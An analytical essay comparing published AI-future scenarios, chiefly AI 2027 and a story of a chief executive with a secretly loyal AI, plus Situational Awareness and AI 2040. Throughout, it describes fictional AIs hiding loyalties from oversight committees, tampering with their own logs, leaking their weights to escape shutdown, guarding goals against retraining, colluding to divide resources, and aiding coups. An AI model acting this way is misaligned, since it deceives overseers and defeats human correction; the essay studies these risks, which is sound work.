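The slowdown ending also has a leading company, alignment that eventually works, and leaders who would like to rule the world. But in that ending a misaligned AI alarms everyone first, and the scrutiny that follows would make a secret loyalty much harder to hide. Kastner's story has no such alarm, so the committee takes over an AI that seems to be working properly.

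The chief executive also acts before the committee exists, but this helps him only because Agent-4's loyalty to him stays hidden. If the committee's members discovered it, they could shut Agent-4 down and go back to an older model.

Easy alignment would also help a chief executive take control, because the government would have less reason to look inside the company. Kastner notes that if alignment were so difficult that only a slowdown coordinated by the government could solve it, a takeover by a chief executive would be less likely, because officials would probably be overseeing the company's internal work. If alignment fails and people still can't check the AI's loyalties, the result is close to the race ending of AI 2027, in which an AI that serves no human deceives the oversight committee as thoroughly as one loyal to the chief executive would.

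### The 2% to 20% estimate

The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. The probability is higher if small groups are counted too, but the team doesn't say how much higher.

The condition matters a lot. It removes every future in which AIs take over and asks how often a chief executive becomes dictator in the rest. To get the overall probability, a reader has to multiply by the chance that AIs don't take over:

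P(chief executive becomes dictator) ≈ P(he does, given no AI takeover) × P(no AI takeover)

Someone who thinks AI takeover is 50% likely would lower the 2% to 20% range to between 1% and 10%, and someone who thinks it is 80% likely would lower it to between 0.4% and 4%. So two people who agree about chief executives can still reach very different overall estimates because they disagree about alignment.

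The futures that meet the condition also vary, including some where alignment is easy and some where governments force a slowdown. Kastner's remark about slowdowns implies that the danger from a chief executive is greater where alignment is easy, so the figure for a world that meets all four assumptions should be well above the team's average.

The range reflects disagreement between team members, and the highest guess is ten times the lowest. It covers every way a chief executive could use AI to become dictator, so the particular sequence of events in the story must be less likely than the range indicates. The team gives no matching figure for a president, so the range can't show that a chief executive is more likely than a president to become dictator.

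Including small groups can only raise the total probability of a takeover. It is less clear whether a group is more likely to succeed than one person. Kastner thinks it might be, because a group has more ways to gain control and leaves fewer people who might blow the whistle. But powerful AIs may make human allies largely unnecessary, and many prominent authoritarian regimes today look more like the work of one person who used others along the way.

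### Could he trust the AI himself?

The first two assumptions are in tension, as Kastner concedes. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could make sure it has the ones they intended. Kastner says that people at leading AI companies fairly often believe both, that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment, and that the first assumption "might very well be false."

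The tension is much weaker if the failure to check is the company's fault. Good tests may exist, but the people who could run them on the chief executive's AIs may never get the chance. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thorough testing or a look at the training data might make secret loyalties easy to find, but auditors may not get enough access, and if one company is far ahead, nobody else may have an AI good enough to examine its models. This version of the assumption seems more believable because it needs only secrecy and a large lead, which the story already has.

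The chief executive has a harder problem, because he can't tell whether an AI is loyal to him or is using him and will turn on him later. The two look the same from the outside, and he can't inspect the AI's goals. Kastner hopes this will deter people who are tempted to try such a takeover. One reader of the story argued that an AI with a secret loyalty has to be good at passing hidden goals to its successor, and could use the same skill to pass on its own goals. Fear of betrayal also holds back some of the leaders in AI 2027, but a chief executive who thinks he is about to lose his company may be less careful.

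Another reader asked whether companies might find it easier to align a superintelligence to one person than to an abstraction like liberal democracy. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, aligning it to one person probably already involves the hard part of the problem, and nobody knows how to do it. If so, a power-hungry executive could not avoid the hard part by aligning the AI to themselves alone.

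### How far would a loyal AI get him?

One critic accepted that Agent-5 would be secretly loyal to the chief executive but doubted that this would make him a dictator. In the story, Agent-5 mostly gives his rivals slightly worse help and tilts the media slightly in his favour. The critic thought the chief executive's odds of becoming a dictator were very low to begin with and guessed, with low confidence, that such subtle moves couldn't raise them more than about tenfold.

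If a loyal AI multiplies the chief executive's odds of taking control by ten, a 0.1% chance (odds of 1 to 999) becomes about 1% (10 to 999), and a 1% chance becomes about 9%. To reach 20%, the top of the team's range, he would have to start at about 2.4%, which is already high for one man becoming dictator of the world. The critic compared Agent-5 to TikTok, which in the critic's view could never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, because it's hard to shift the balance of power that far without the losers noticing.

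Others replied that Agent-5 is a collective of millions. One robot would need to be vastly superhuman at fighting to defeat an army, but a million robots might do it with only expert skill. Kastner tentatively thought that an AI as good at politics as the best humans would already have a big chance of succeeding if it knew what everyone wanted and could influence them all at once. The chief executive also starts with power and prestige, which makes the AI's task easier.

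The critic had also assumed a weaker AI than the one in AI 2027, where Agent-5 is wildly superhuman at politics by the end of 2027. After someone pointed this out, the critic found the story more plausible and agreed that manipulation by such an AI would more likely than not succeed. The remaining disagreement is about how good AIs will become at politics, and how soon. 80,000 Hours lists a low limit on how persuasive AIs can become among the reasons power might stay distributed. The factor of ten also applies only to quiet manipulation, and the critic acknowledged that a loyal Agent-5 could be dangerous in many other ways.

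### Company executives in other stories

Full narratives in which a single chief executive takes control are rare. The closest example is a short illustrative story in the 80,000 Hours profile, in which the executives of two companies win.

In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds an AI that can do research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

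By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The President proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, that would give them 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI systems. The council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and the proposal is abandoned. By 2035 the two companies' AIs draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options. The executives could take over the council openly, but they don't need to because it already makes the decisions they want.

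As in Kastner's story, the AIs serve someone other than their official masters, and weaker AIs can't detect it. The main differences are that Apex's executives need six years and that the story doesn't depend on one man's decision to take over. The executives gain much of their influence by supplying services that the council relies on, so removing a single ambitious person might not change much.

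Apex also starts without a commanding lead, though this differs less from OpenBrain's position than it seems to. OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals in Kastner's story, and Apex's competitors are also months behind. In both stories, the government then consolidates the country's AI development, which gives the leading company more influence than its technical lead alone would. Government consolidation can therefore partly substitute for the third assumption.

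A smaller lead would make the quiet version harder. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario in the OpenBrain setting, notes that a few companies were competing for first place at the beginning of 2026, and puts two rivals just one month behind OpenBrain. Their AIs would be much more likely to notice something wrong with Agent-5 than the weaker rival AIs in Kastner's story.

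The Omega Team in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* hides the existence of its AI, while Kastner's chief executive lets the whole country use his and hides only whom it serves. Kastner's scenario fits better with companies that sell their AIs to the public, and it gives the chief executive influence wherever people use his AI.

### What a government could do

Kastner thinks that "an appropriately concerned government" should be able to stop company insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. The government could start by requiring companies to be open about what they are doing. It would also need tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive, before AIs can hide their goals and pass them on. The AIs a company uses internally should also follow the Spec, so that no executive has a private AI that will do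 anything he asks.

This is a fairly hopeful view, but it depends on the government acting early. In the story, the President creates a committee with real legal powers but is only a few months too late. A government that waits for clear evidence of a coup would probably act too late, because the coup leaves very little.

The AI's loyalty to the chief executive might not need to be secret. Kastner describes a chief executive who benefits from a Spec that is vague about whether the AI ultimately answers to him. The people who notice may be loyal to him or feel unable to do anything about it. In that case, an audit for hidden loyalties wouldn't be enough. Someone outside the company would also have to read the Spec and have the power to demand changes.

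Kastner also warns policymakers against focusing too much on a chief executive, since the head of state in the United States or China, or a small group, could play the same role. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, reports in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some people who worry about deliberate power grabs worry mostly about the head of an AI company, and others mostly about a head of state. This difference affects which safeguards look sensible. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

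## How scenarios portray the US government, China and other states

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks AI would be safer under a government's control than a company's. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and in June 2024 he published a 165-page monograph online called *Situational Awareness*. A response in Lawfare called for close scrutiny of his assumptions, partly because he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

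In *Situational Awareness: IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running the country's effort to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expects officials to start late and then move very fast. In his account, people become alarmed as models grow more capable, perhaps by helping a novice make a bioweapon or by hacking critical systems, and as Chinese spies are discovered inside the leading companies. He compares the speed of the response to March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. He compares the late start to the development of the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

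Aschenbrenner imagines the Project as something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers. It needn't involve literal nationalisation. In his scenario, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site and the companies merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

He expects the state to prevail mostly because companies can't protect superintelligence from spies. If stealing a model became Chinese intelligence's top priority, a private firm would need vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only a government can supply. He also thinks officials won't let a chief executive command what would be the world's most powerful weapon, and he compares this to giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal. During a crisis, someone will also have to decide whether to delay a training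 run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, while China races ahead. He doesn't trust competing startups with that decision, though he isn't confident that the government would make it well.

These are better reasons for wanting a government project than for expecting one. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, and says the Project is inevitable whether or not it turns out to be good. But governments often fail to act when they have good reasons to, and the evidence so far is against his prediction. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his forecasts as of 21 May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, had some support or were on track. But the companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and the democracies hadn't formed a coalition. Some deadlines run to 2027 or later, so he could still be right. So far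 his forecasts, like Kokotajlo's 2021 story, have been more accurate about technology than about politics.

### Who would command the Project

Aschenbrenner wants "a sane chain of command" but doesn't say who would be at the top. He writes of "whoever they put in charge" and admits that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. But he wants superintelligence to come under the existing military chain of command, which ends with the President. By default, then, the Project would give the President formal authority over the AIs.

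Situational Awareness relies on old institutions to restrain whoever is in command. It argues that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but a centuries-old system of laws, courts and norms prevents this, in part because generals refuse illegal orders. Nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by letting private companies have their own. Congress would also have a role, paying for the Project, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. That would be an improvement on the Manhattan Project, which even the Vice President didn't know about. Allied democracies would be another check, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

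The weakest of the safeguards Aschenbrenner lists is that generals would refuse illegal orders. He notes that a chief executive could stage a coup without his employees' cooperation, because AIs would by then be doing most of their work. The same reasoning applies to soldiers. He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and if AIs operate whatever replaces it, an officer who refuses an illegal order may no longer be able to stop anyone from carrying it out. The long record of American institutions comes from a time when armies needed people. Training the AIs to refuse illegal orders might restore the safeguard, but he doesn't list it.

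AI 2027 takes a similar route, through a defence contract and a merger of the companies, but executives keep about half the seats on the Oversight Committee. Congress also has less influence than in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where it pays for the computers. In AI 2027 the companies build their own datacentres, so the administration can expand a contract without asking legislators for trillions of dollars.

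A President could also take control alone, as both AI 2027 and Kastner warn. The Project would probably make this easier than the committee does, because a President at the top of a single chain of command would have no executives to outvote him and perhaps no rivals reading his conversations with the AIs.

### How China falls behind in AI 2027

Besides the US, China is the only country in AI 2027 with a serious chance of controlling the most advanced AI. In mid-2026 its General Secretary still prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. Hawks in the party persuade him that he can't keep ignoring the race, and he starts to nationalise AI research. Chinese AI companies first share ideas, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, with a new datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

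AI 2027 assumes a Chinese state competent enough to merge rival firms within about a year and to send more than 80% of its new AI chips to one site. The motive it gives for this nationalisation is less convincing. One reader complained that the scenario's General Secretary behaves more like Kokotajlo than like Xi Jinping, and that the state apparatus would hardly notice the modest lag in algorithms that seems to prompt the nationalisation.

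China's main handicap is a shortage of chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate in a note that its AI computing power doubles in the year to mid-2026. They attribute a little over half of the increase to Huawei's chips, 30% to smuggling and the rest to legal imports. Other countries are adding computing power too, so China's share of the world total falls from about 12% in mid-2026 to 10% in August 2027, compared with 70% for all American companies together.

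In AI 2027, China tries to catch up by stealing OpenBrain's model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. Its leaders expect only one chance, so they wait for something better than Agent-1 and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the model from each, finishing in under two hours. AI 2027 ranks the Chinese intelligence agencies among the best in the world, though their spies are often less committed and many cooperate only because they have families in China.

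Even after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind in August and moving at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer computers. AI 2027 describes DeepCent's work as very impressive given its limited resources, and the gap doesn't depend on Chinese researchers being worse than American ones. The scenario also acknowledges that brilliant people could once compensate for missing chips, as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek did. By late 2027, however, AIs do all the research in both countries, and the side with more chips can run more of them.

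### The failed talks and the disloyal AI

In AI 2027, China expects to lose the race and approaches American diplomats about arms control in August 2027, without success. By December the two countries' models are about equally good, because OpenBrain has slowed down to work on safety. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, so China expects to fall behind again. It wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if they don't.

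In AI 2027, the US and Chinese governments could check compliance with a deal in several ways, such as having inspectors confirm that chips are switched off or using tamper-resistant devices to report what each chip is doing. The AIs think a fairly aggressive version of this could work. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in or is convinced that the technology would expose cheating, so they make no deal, and Washington tightens its export controls. China wants a treaty because it is losing, while the United States, which is ahead, sees less need for one. AI 2040, by the same team, recommends the kind of deal that fails here.

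DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned in the same way Agent-4 was. OpenBrain was able to go back to a safer design because it could take over its rivals' computers. DeepCent can't do that, so it looks for alignment methods that reduce performance only slightly, and the party lets itself believe that one will work. This is the least flattering step for China, but OpenBrain makes much the same mistake in the race ending, and China has no whistleblower to prompt a rethink.

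By June 2028 the Chinese government cannot reliably tell whether its AI, DeepCent-2, is loyal. American diplomats say that it probably isn't and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to run some American-designed tests on their own computers, but DeepCent-2 may well be in charge of security there, and the tests find nothing wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that even an excellent lie detector wouldn't help American officials convince China, because China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might sabotage one they built themselves.

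In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray the Chinese government. Under its proposal, the American AI, Safer-4, would get the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese state with an American puppet. The American and Chinese publics hear only about a peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, so American leaders know that China is signing a treaty negotiated by an AI that has betrayed it.

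Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the AI systems sabotage the party's attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, assisted by drones, leads to democratic elections. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control".

The elections let Chinese voters choose who holds formal office, but they don't give anyone in China control of the AIs that planned the coup. The American AIs among them answer to the Oversight Committee, or to whoever has replaced it by then. In effect, the Communist Party has lost power to a foreign-led order that the new Chinese government would find very hard to leave.

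AI 2027 also says much less about who would control AI within China. It shows American leaders voting, bargaining and fantasising about taking over the world, but describes China's leaders only as a General Secretary, hawks and doves. Nobody at the Chinese company DeepCent tries to make the AIs secretly loyal to himself, and the General Secretary doesn't order them to obey him ahead of the party. The scenario doesn't explain why only Americans would be tempted to take control for themselves.

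### China specialists and Chinese readers

AI 2027 and American policy share some assumptions that China specialists dispute. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that the first country past some threshold gains a decisive advantage, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can and will copy the leader. It compares this to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. Restricting chips hasn't preserved the American lead. Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models have fallen from 12–14 months to two or three.

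The nuclear comparison is a weaker objection to AI 2027 than it seems, because a four-year monopoly would outlast the roughly three years between the first superhuman coder in March 2027 and the coup in China. A narrow gap also fits the story, in which DeepCent is two months behind when it is best informed. The main disagreement is about whether extra computing power can turn a small lead into a lasting one once AIs do the research. If it can't, DeepCent-2 would have much less reason to accept the smaller share, and an American-led world in 2030 would be hard to explain.

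Chinese companies have also adapted to the shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's World AI Conference, calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs still want more advanced chips, but they have reorganised their work around the chips they have. This has drawbacks, including the time engineers spend fitting models to domestic hardware. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected something similar. They think the problems with using mixed and lower-quality chips can mostly be solved through effort and testing, and in their story the stolen Agent-2 solves most of them within about a month. DeepCent still has half as much computing power as OpenBrain afterwards.

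The party in AI 2027 looks somewhat too trusting of its AI. A contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the same conference suggested that his wording could show growing worry about AI behaving unpredictably. An essay in the party's top theory journal a day earlier seemed to favour a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. But the party in AI 2027 doesn't fully trust its AIs at first. It comes to rely on them after they have performed well for months, while a stronger rival is pulling ahead, and a speech in 2026 is weak evidence about what leaders would do then.

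China's prospects also depend heavily on Taiwan. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an alternative story with the same two companies, begins its race after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has ceased to exist. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build. OpenBrain still has the largest cluster but can't scale its models up much further, and China pools its resources in an all-out attempt to overtake. In AI 2027, TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, but China never attacks. An attack would cost China its own supply of smuggled Taiwanese chips, but the American lead still depends on China not attacking.

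*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that people in China could open the scenario's website without a VPN, even though the site describes the fall of the Chinese Communist Party. The study covered nine items, including news reports, videos and blog posts. Some writers took AI 2027 seriously as a forecast and discussed alignment and the rivalry with the United States. Others called it alarmist or treated it as a science-fiction thought experiment. Most items drew little response, and several gave the same wrong page count, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

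The coverage cut politically sensitive material. One reader of the study pointed out that this included DeepCent's shortage of computing power and the Chinese thefts. People who knew AI 2027 only from these reports may not have known how it portrays their country, so their silence on the subject is weak evidence of their views.

Chinese interest in these scenarios grew later. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* counted more than 20 Chinese articles on AI 2027 and 13 on Situational Awareness. Some of the articles on Situational Awareness appeared a year after it was published, prompted by Aschenbrenner's hedge fund returns. Most of the items tracked had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, a modest audience by Chinese standards, and view counts can't show what officials thought.

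### Countries that watch from outside

Other governments do very little in AI 2027. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 but has waited too long, and the algorithmic secrets its spies get are of little use because it has no notable AI project. Its propaganda bots, like China's, help turn the American public against AI. In February 2028 it hints at "strategic countermeasures", which the story never mentions again. This seems a small role for a country with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, especially since American officials in the story have already asked whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

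In AI 2027, European leaders react to decisions made elsewhere. OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models in the EU, so officials there know little about them. After the October leak, European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but OpenBrain continues its work. Some Europeans later call for their own AI project but lack the capabilities to build one. The US government gives even close allies only limited access to Agent-3, and only when it wants their goodwill. These allies are furious when they learn how much better the newest model is.

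Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives allies a larger part because they have things the Project needs. Japan and South Korea have a place in the chip supply chain, Britain has DeepMind, and NATO countries have industrial capacity.

AI 2027 gives one sentence to the Middle East, Africa and South America, in which they recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". Basic income and foreign aid later end poverty in developing countries, but no one consults the people there about what the AIs should do.

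The scenarios give China a larger role than other countries outside the US, which the distribution of chips doesn't fully explain. If American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, everyone else has 20%, twice China's share. China matters more because one government directs its chips towards one project, while the other 20% has many owners in many countries. A coalition that pooled half of that 20% would have as much computing power as China.

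AI 2027 doesn't discuss such a coalition. The coalition would probably run out of time, since China needs about a year to centralise its AI research and most other governments don't hear about Agent-4 until October 2027. If progress were slower, lack of time would be a much weaker explanation, and more countries might matter.

### African scenarios

African Futures and Innovation, a programme of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, has four scenarios for the world up to 2050: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and World@War. It uses them to study what global changes could mean for Africa. The programme revisits these scenarios in *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026) and concedes that it had underestimated the pace of AI. The article bases its picture of the near future on a forecast that is evidently AI 2027.

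World@War is the worst of the four scenarios. A series of conflicts begins in the Middle East or elsewhere, and AI eventually does the fighting. China gains the most. Its economy is 60% larger than the American one in 2050, compared with 22% in the programme's business-as-usual forecast. The world order centres on China because Western alliances don't survive.

AI 2027 ends with the United States in charge, partly because it looks at AI chips over about three years, while the African programme looks mainly at economic weight over 25 years. China's size in 2050 would matter little if superintelligence had already settled the contest by 2030. The programme admits that World@War doesn't adequately account for AI outside human control, so the Chinese-led outcome is a forecast for a world where AI changes warfare but doesn't take over.

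The article estimates the gap between the United States and China at seven months, treats this as near parity, and argues that it is a good thing, citing nuclear weapons as a precedent. The only country to use them did so when no other country had them, and the superpowers negotiated controls once each could destroy the other. In AI 2027, the two countries have equally capable models in December 2027 but don't reach a deal, because both governments expect the United States to pull ahead. For parity to lead to controls on AI, both governments would have to expect it to last.

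African Futures and Innovation gives Africa no control over advanced AI. In World@War, growth and poverty reduction stall or reverse because the continent depends on a stable international system, and most of the remedies are for Washington and Beijing to adopt. The article opposes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a proprietary model has an owner who can switch it off. African governments could run an open model themselves, whereas the company able to switch off a proprietary one would usually be American or Chinese. The article acknowledges that private control is also a problem, but treats terrorists with a powerful model as the greater risk.

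Africa therefore gets more attention here mainly because the programme's question was how global events affect Africa, while AI 2027 is about how superintelligence arrives and what happens next. The two hardly disagree about African influence. The article adds an account of who would be harmed by a war between great powers, which AI 2027 mostly leaves out, but it doesn't identify any African source of power that Kokotajlo and colleagues overlooked. European scenarios may likewise focus on Europe for reasons other than its influence. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, chose its scenarios partly for their use in policy planning. A region's ability to withhold something from the leading AI projects would be better evidence that it matters. Japan and South Korea, for example, could withhold parts of the chip supply chain.

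## Scenarios with several rival developers, and a plan to spread control

AI 2027 and Kastner's story both depend on one company, OpenBrain, staying ahead of every other American developer. If several companies had equally good AI, it would seem harder for any one group to take control. The AI Futures Project published two scenarios in 2026 that involve several companies. In the earlier one, three American companies race each other and a misaligned AI fights for its survival. In AI 2040: Plan A, the US and Chinese governments keep many companies at similar levels of AI capability until superintelligence arrives in 2040.

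### Three companies become one

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* makes two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Agent-4, the misaligned AI that OpenBrain shuts down in the slowdown ending, has made plans to survive a shutdown. The author, who wrote the scenario on a training programme for AI safety researchers, also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. He thinks these events are the most likely given his assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose them and find them at least plausible.

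At first the companies' executives are in charge, but each fears losing to the other two. Some want more time to fix their models, while others argue that being first brings in revenue and investment, and the second group wins. Then a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. After public protests, Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for national security tests. Legislators do noticeably better here than in AI 2027.

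In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision. The main benefit of having rivals is that the government can examine OpenBrain's best AI with one that another company built. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 tampers with its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The President still decides that he can't let an AI run if it is more likely than not misaligned, and he orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Having Elara-3 to fall back on probably makes that order easier to give.

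In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the White House creates an Oversight Committee like the one in AI 2027. Three rival developers have become one project in less than a year. Because the developers were competing, the President could choose between AIs, and he chose Elaris's.

### Agent-4 looks for allies abroad

Before the shutdown, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy teams up with the misaligned AI of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, which already chooses the company's experiments and handles its security. DeepCent later freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then other copies have escaped to small datacentres around the world. Agent-4 publishes its own weights and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the Americans shut it down because it refused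 to be a tool of American dominance, and that with its help these countries could avoid becoming client states.

For a few weeks, this gives smaller countries something to bargain with. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4, but also sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that let inspectors into their large datacentres. Its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, get seats on the Oversight Committee and votes on a few high-stakes decisions. In AI 2027, allies get only limited access to an older model. They probably get more in this scenario because foreign governments have another supplier.

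More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, turn down the American offer. They would rather have their own copy of a leading AI than rent one from Washington, and many of them put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles. Each government has formal authority over its copy and believes it can shut it down. But all the copies pursue Agent-4's goals, which it has learned to protect against retraining, so their spread gives the same AI influence in a dozen more countries.

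### The AIs make a deal

In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10% and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. DeepCent's AI gets the largest share because it has more computers than Agent-4 and the trust of the Chinese Communist Party.

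Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts. The other governments hear only about an arms control treaty. Only the highest levels of the US government know about the division of space, so the allies on the Oversight Committee apparently never vote on it, although they had been promised votes on decisions of this size.

The treaty at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. During 2028, factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three other AIs designed to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. By the end of the year, it runs on most of the world's AI chips. Authoritarian governments later fall, the United States leads a world government, and people permanently lose three-quarters of space.

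The US government therefore ends up in control of Earth with the help of an AI that serves it, but beyond Earth it has to respect a bargain that it can't renegotiate. One reader asked what owning part of space would mean once AIs control resources directly. Another answered that ownership would mean roughly what it means today, with Consensus-1's robots as the police. If so, because no human set Consensus-1's goals, the final say belongs to whatever did set them.

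The author was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending of AI 2027. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both had problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects the world or his own lack of imagination. He also thinks the treaty could plausibly break down and lead to a world war, and says he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

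This is some evidence that a race with several rivals may not end with several rulers. The evidence is weaker because the author took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and worked with the same team. The November merger is more convincing, because a government that fears both a misaligned AI and a Chinese lead has strong reasons to combine its AI companies, however many there are.

### The deal in AI 2040

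AI 2040: Plan A is meant to remove that pressure. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It came out on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation that the AI Futures Project team considers "plausible enough to aim for". Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

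Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists several alternatives that the team compares with Plan A. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects, Plan C is to spend some of the American lead on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to halt development indefinitely.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a co-author this time, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when it benefits them. By the late 2020s, several alarming advances convince the US government that AI is getting out of hand. It can't slow down alone without letting China pull ahead, so the President proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie.

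Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them.
2. They track down the existing chips, mostly through sales records and because giant datacentres are hard to hide. The team expects them to find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed datacentres, where each side's auditors and monitoring devices can check what the other is doing.

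*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the world stops large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. Negotiations take place during the pause, and companies then resume training new models under common rules. If the deal breaks down, each government can destroy much of the other's AI computing power, though it should expect to lose its own in return.

The plan can't last forever. Alexander points out that arms control agreements tend to collapse, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. But the team estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. The two governments therefore have perhaps ten or fifteen years to prepare whatever comes next.

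### Who gives the orders

During the 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still own their datacentres and sell access to the AIs they train. Customers give the AIs most of their everyday instructions. No person or group has ultimate command of all the leading AIs, unlike in AI 2027, where the Oversight Committee does.

The two governments set a ceiling on how capable those AIs may become and raise it together, so either can in effect block an increase by refusing. Other countries agree to follow the rules and in return get datacentres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. But Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their inclusion a nice gesture, since no other country can do much with AI by itself. AI 2040 calls the whole group the Consortium.

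An episode from 2031 shows how a veto would work. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety tests, because they examine a model before anyone uses it. Experts around the world discuss the discovery in public. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American ones want to ban it, and the dispute reaches the US President. He calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The two leaders make the decision, though the public can influence it. In general, the Consortium bans whatever most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

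In the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human geniuses, the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capability. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment and on most other problems. Because the plan doesn't assume that they are trustworthy, they stay in guarded datacentres while AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Rival AIs have years to test each other under this plan, compared with a week in the middle of a crisis in the scenario with three American companies.

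Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, people give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. An American president and a Chinese leader still make policy, but they no longer have final authority over the use of force. If either leader tries to use nuclear weapons in a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses. The AIs then build superintelligence, although Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they thought it necessary.

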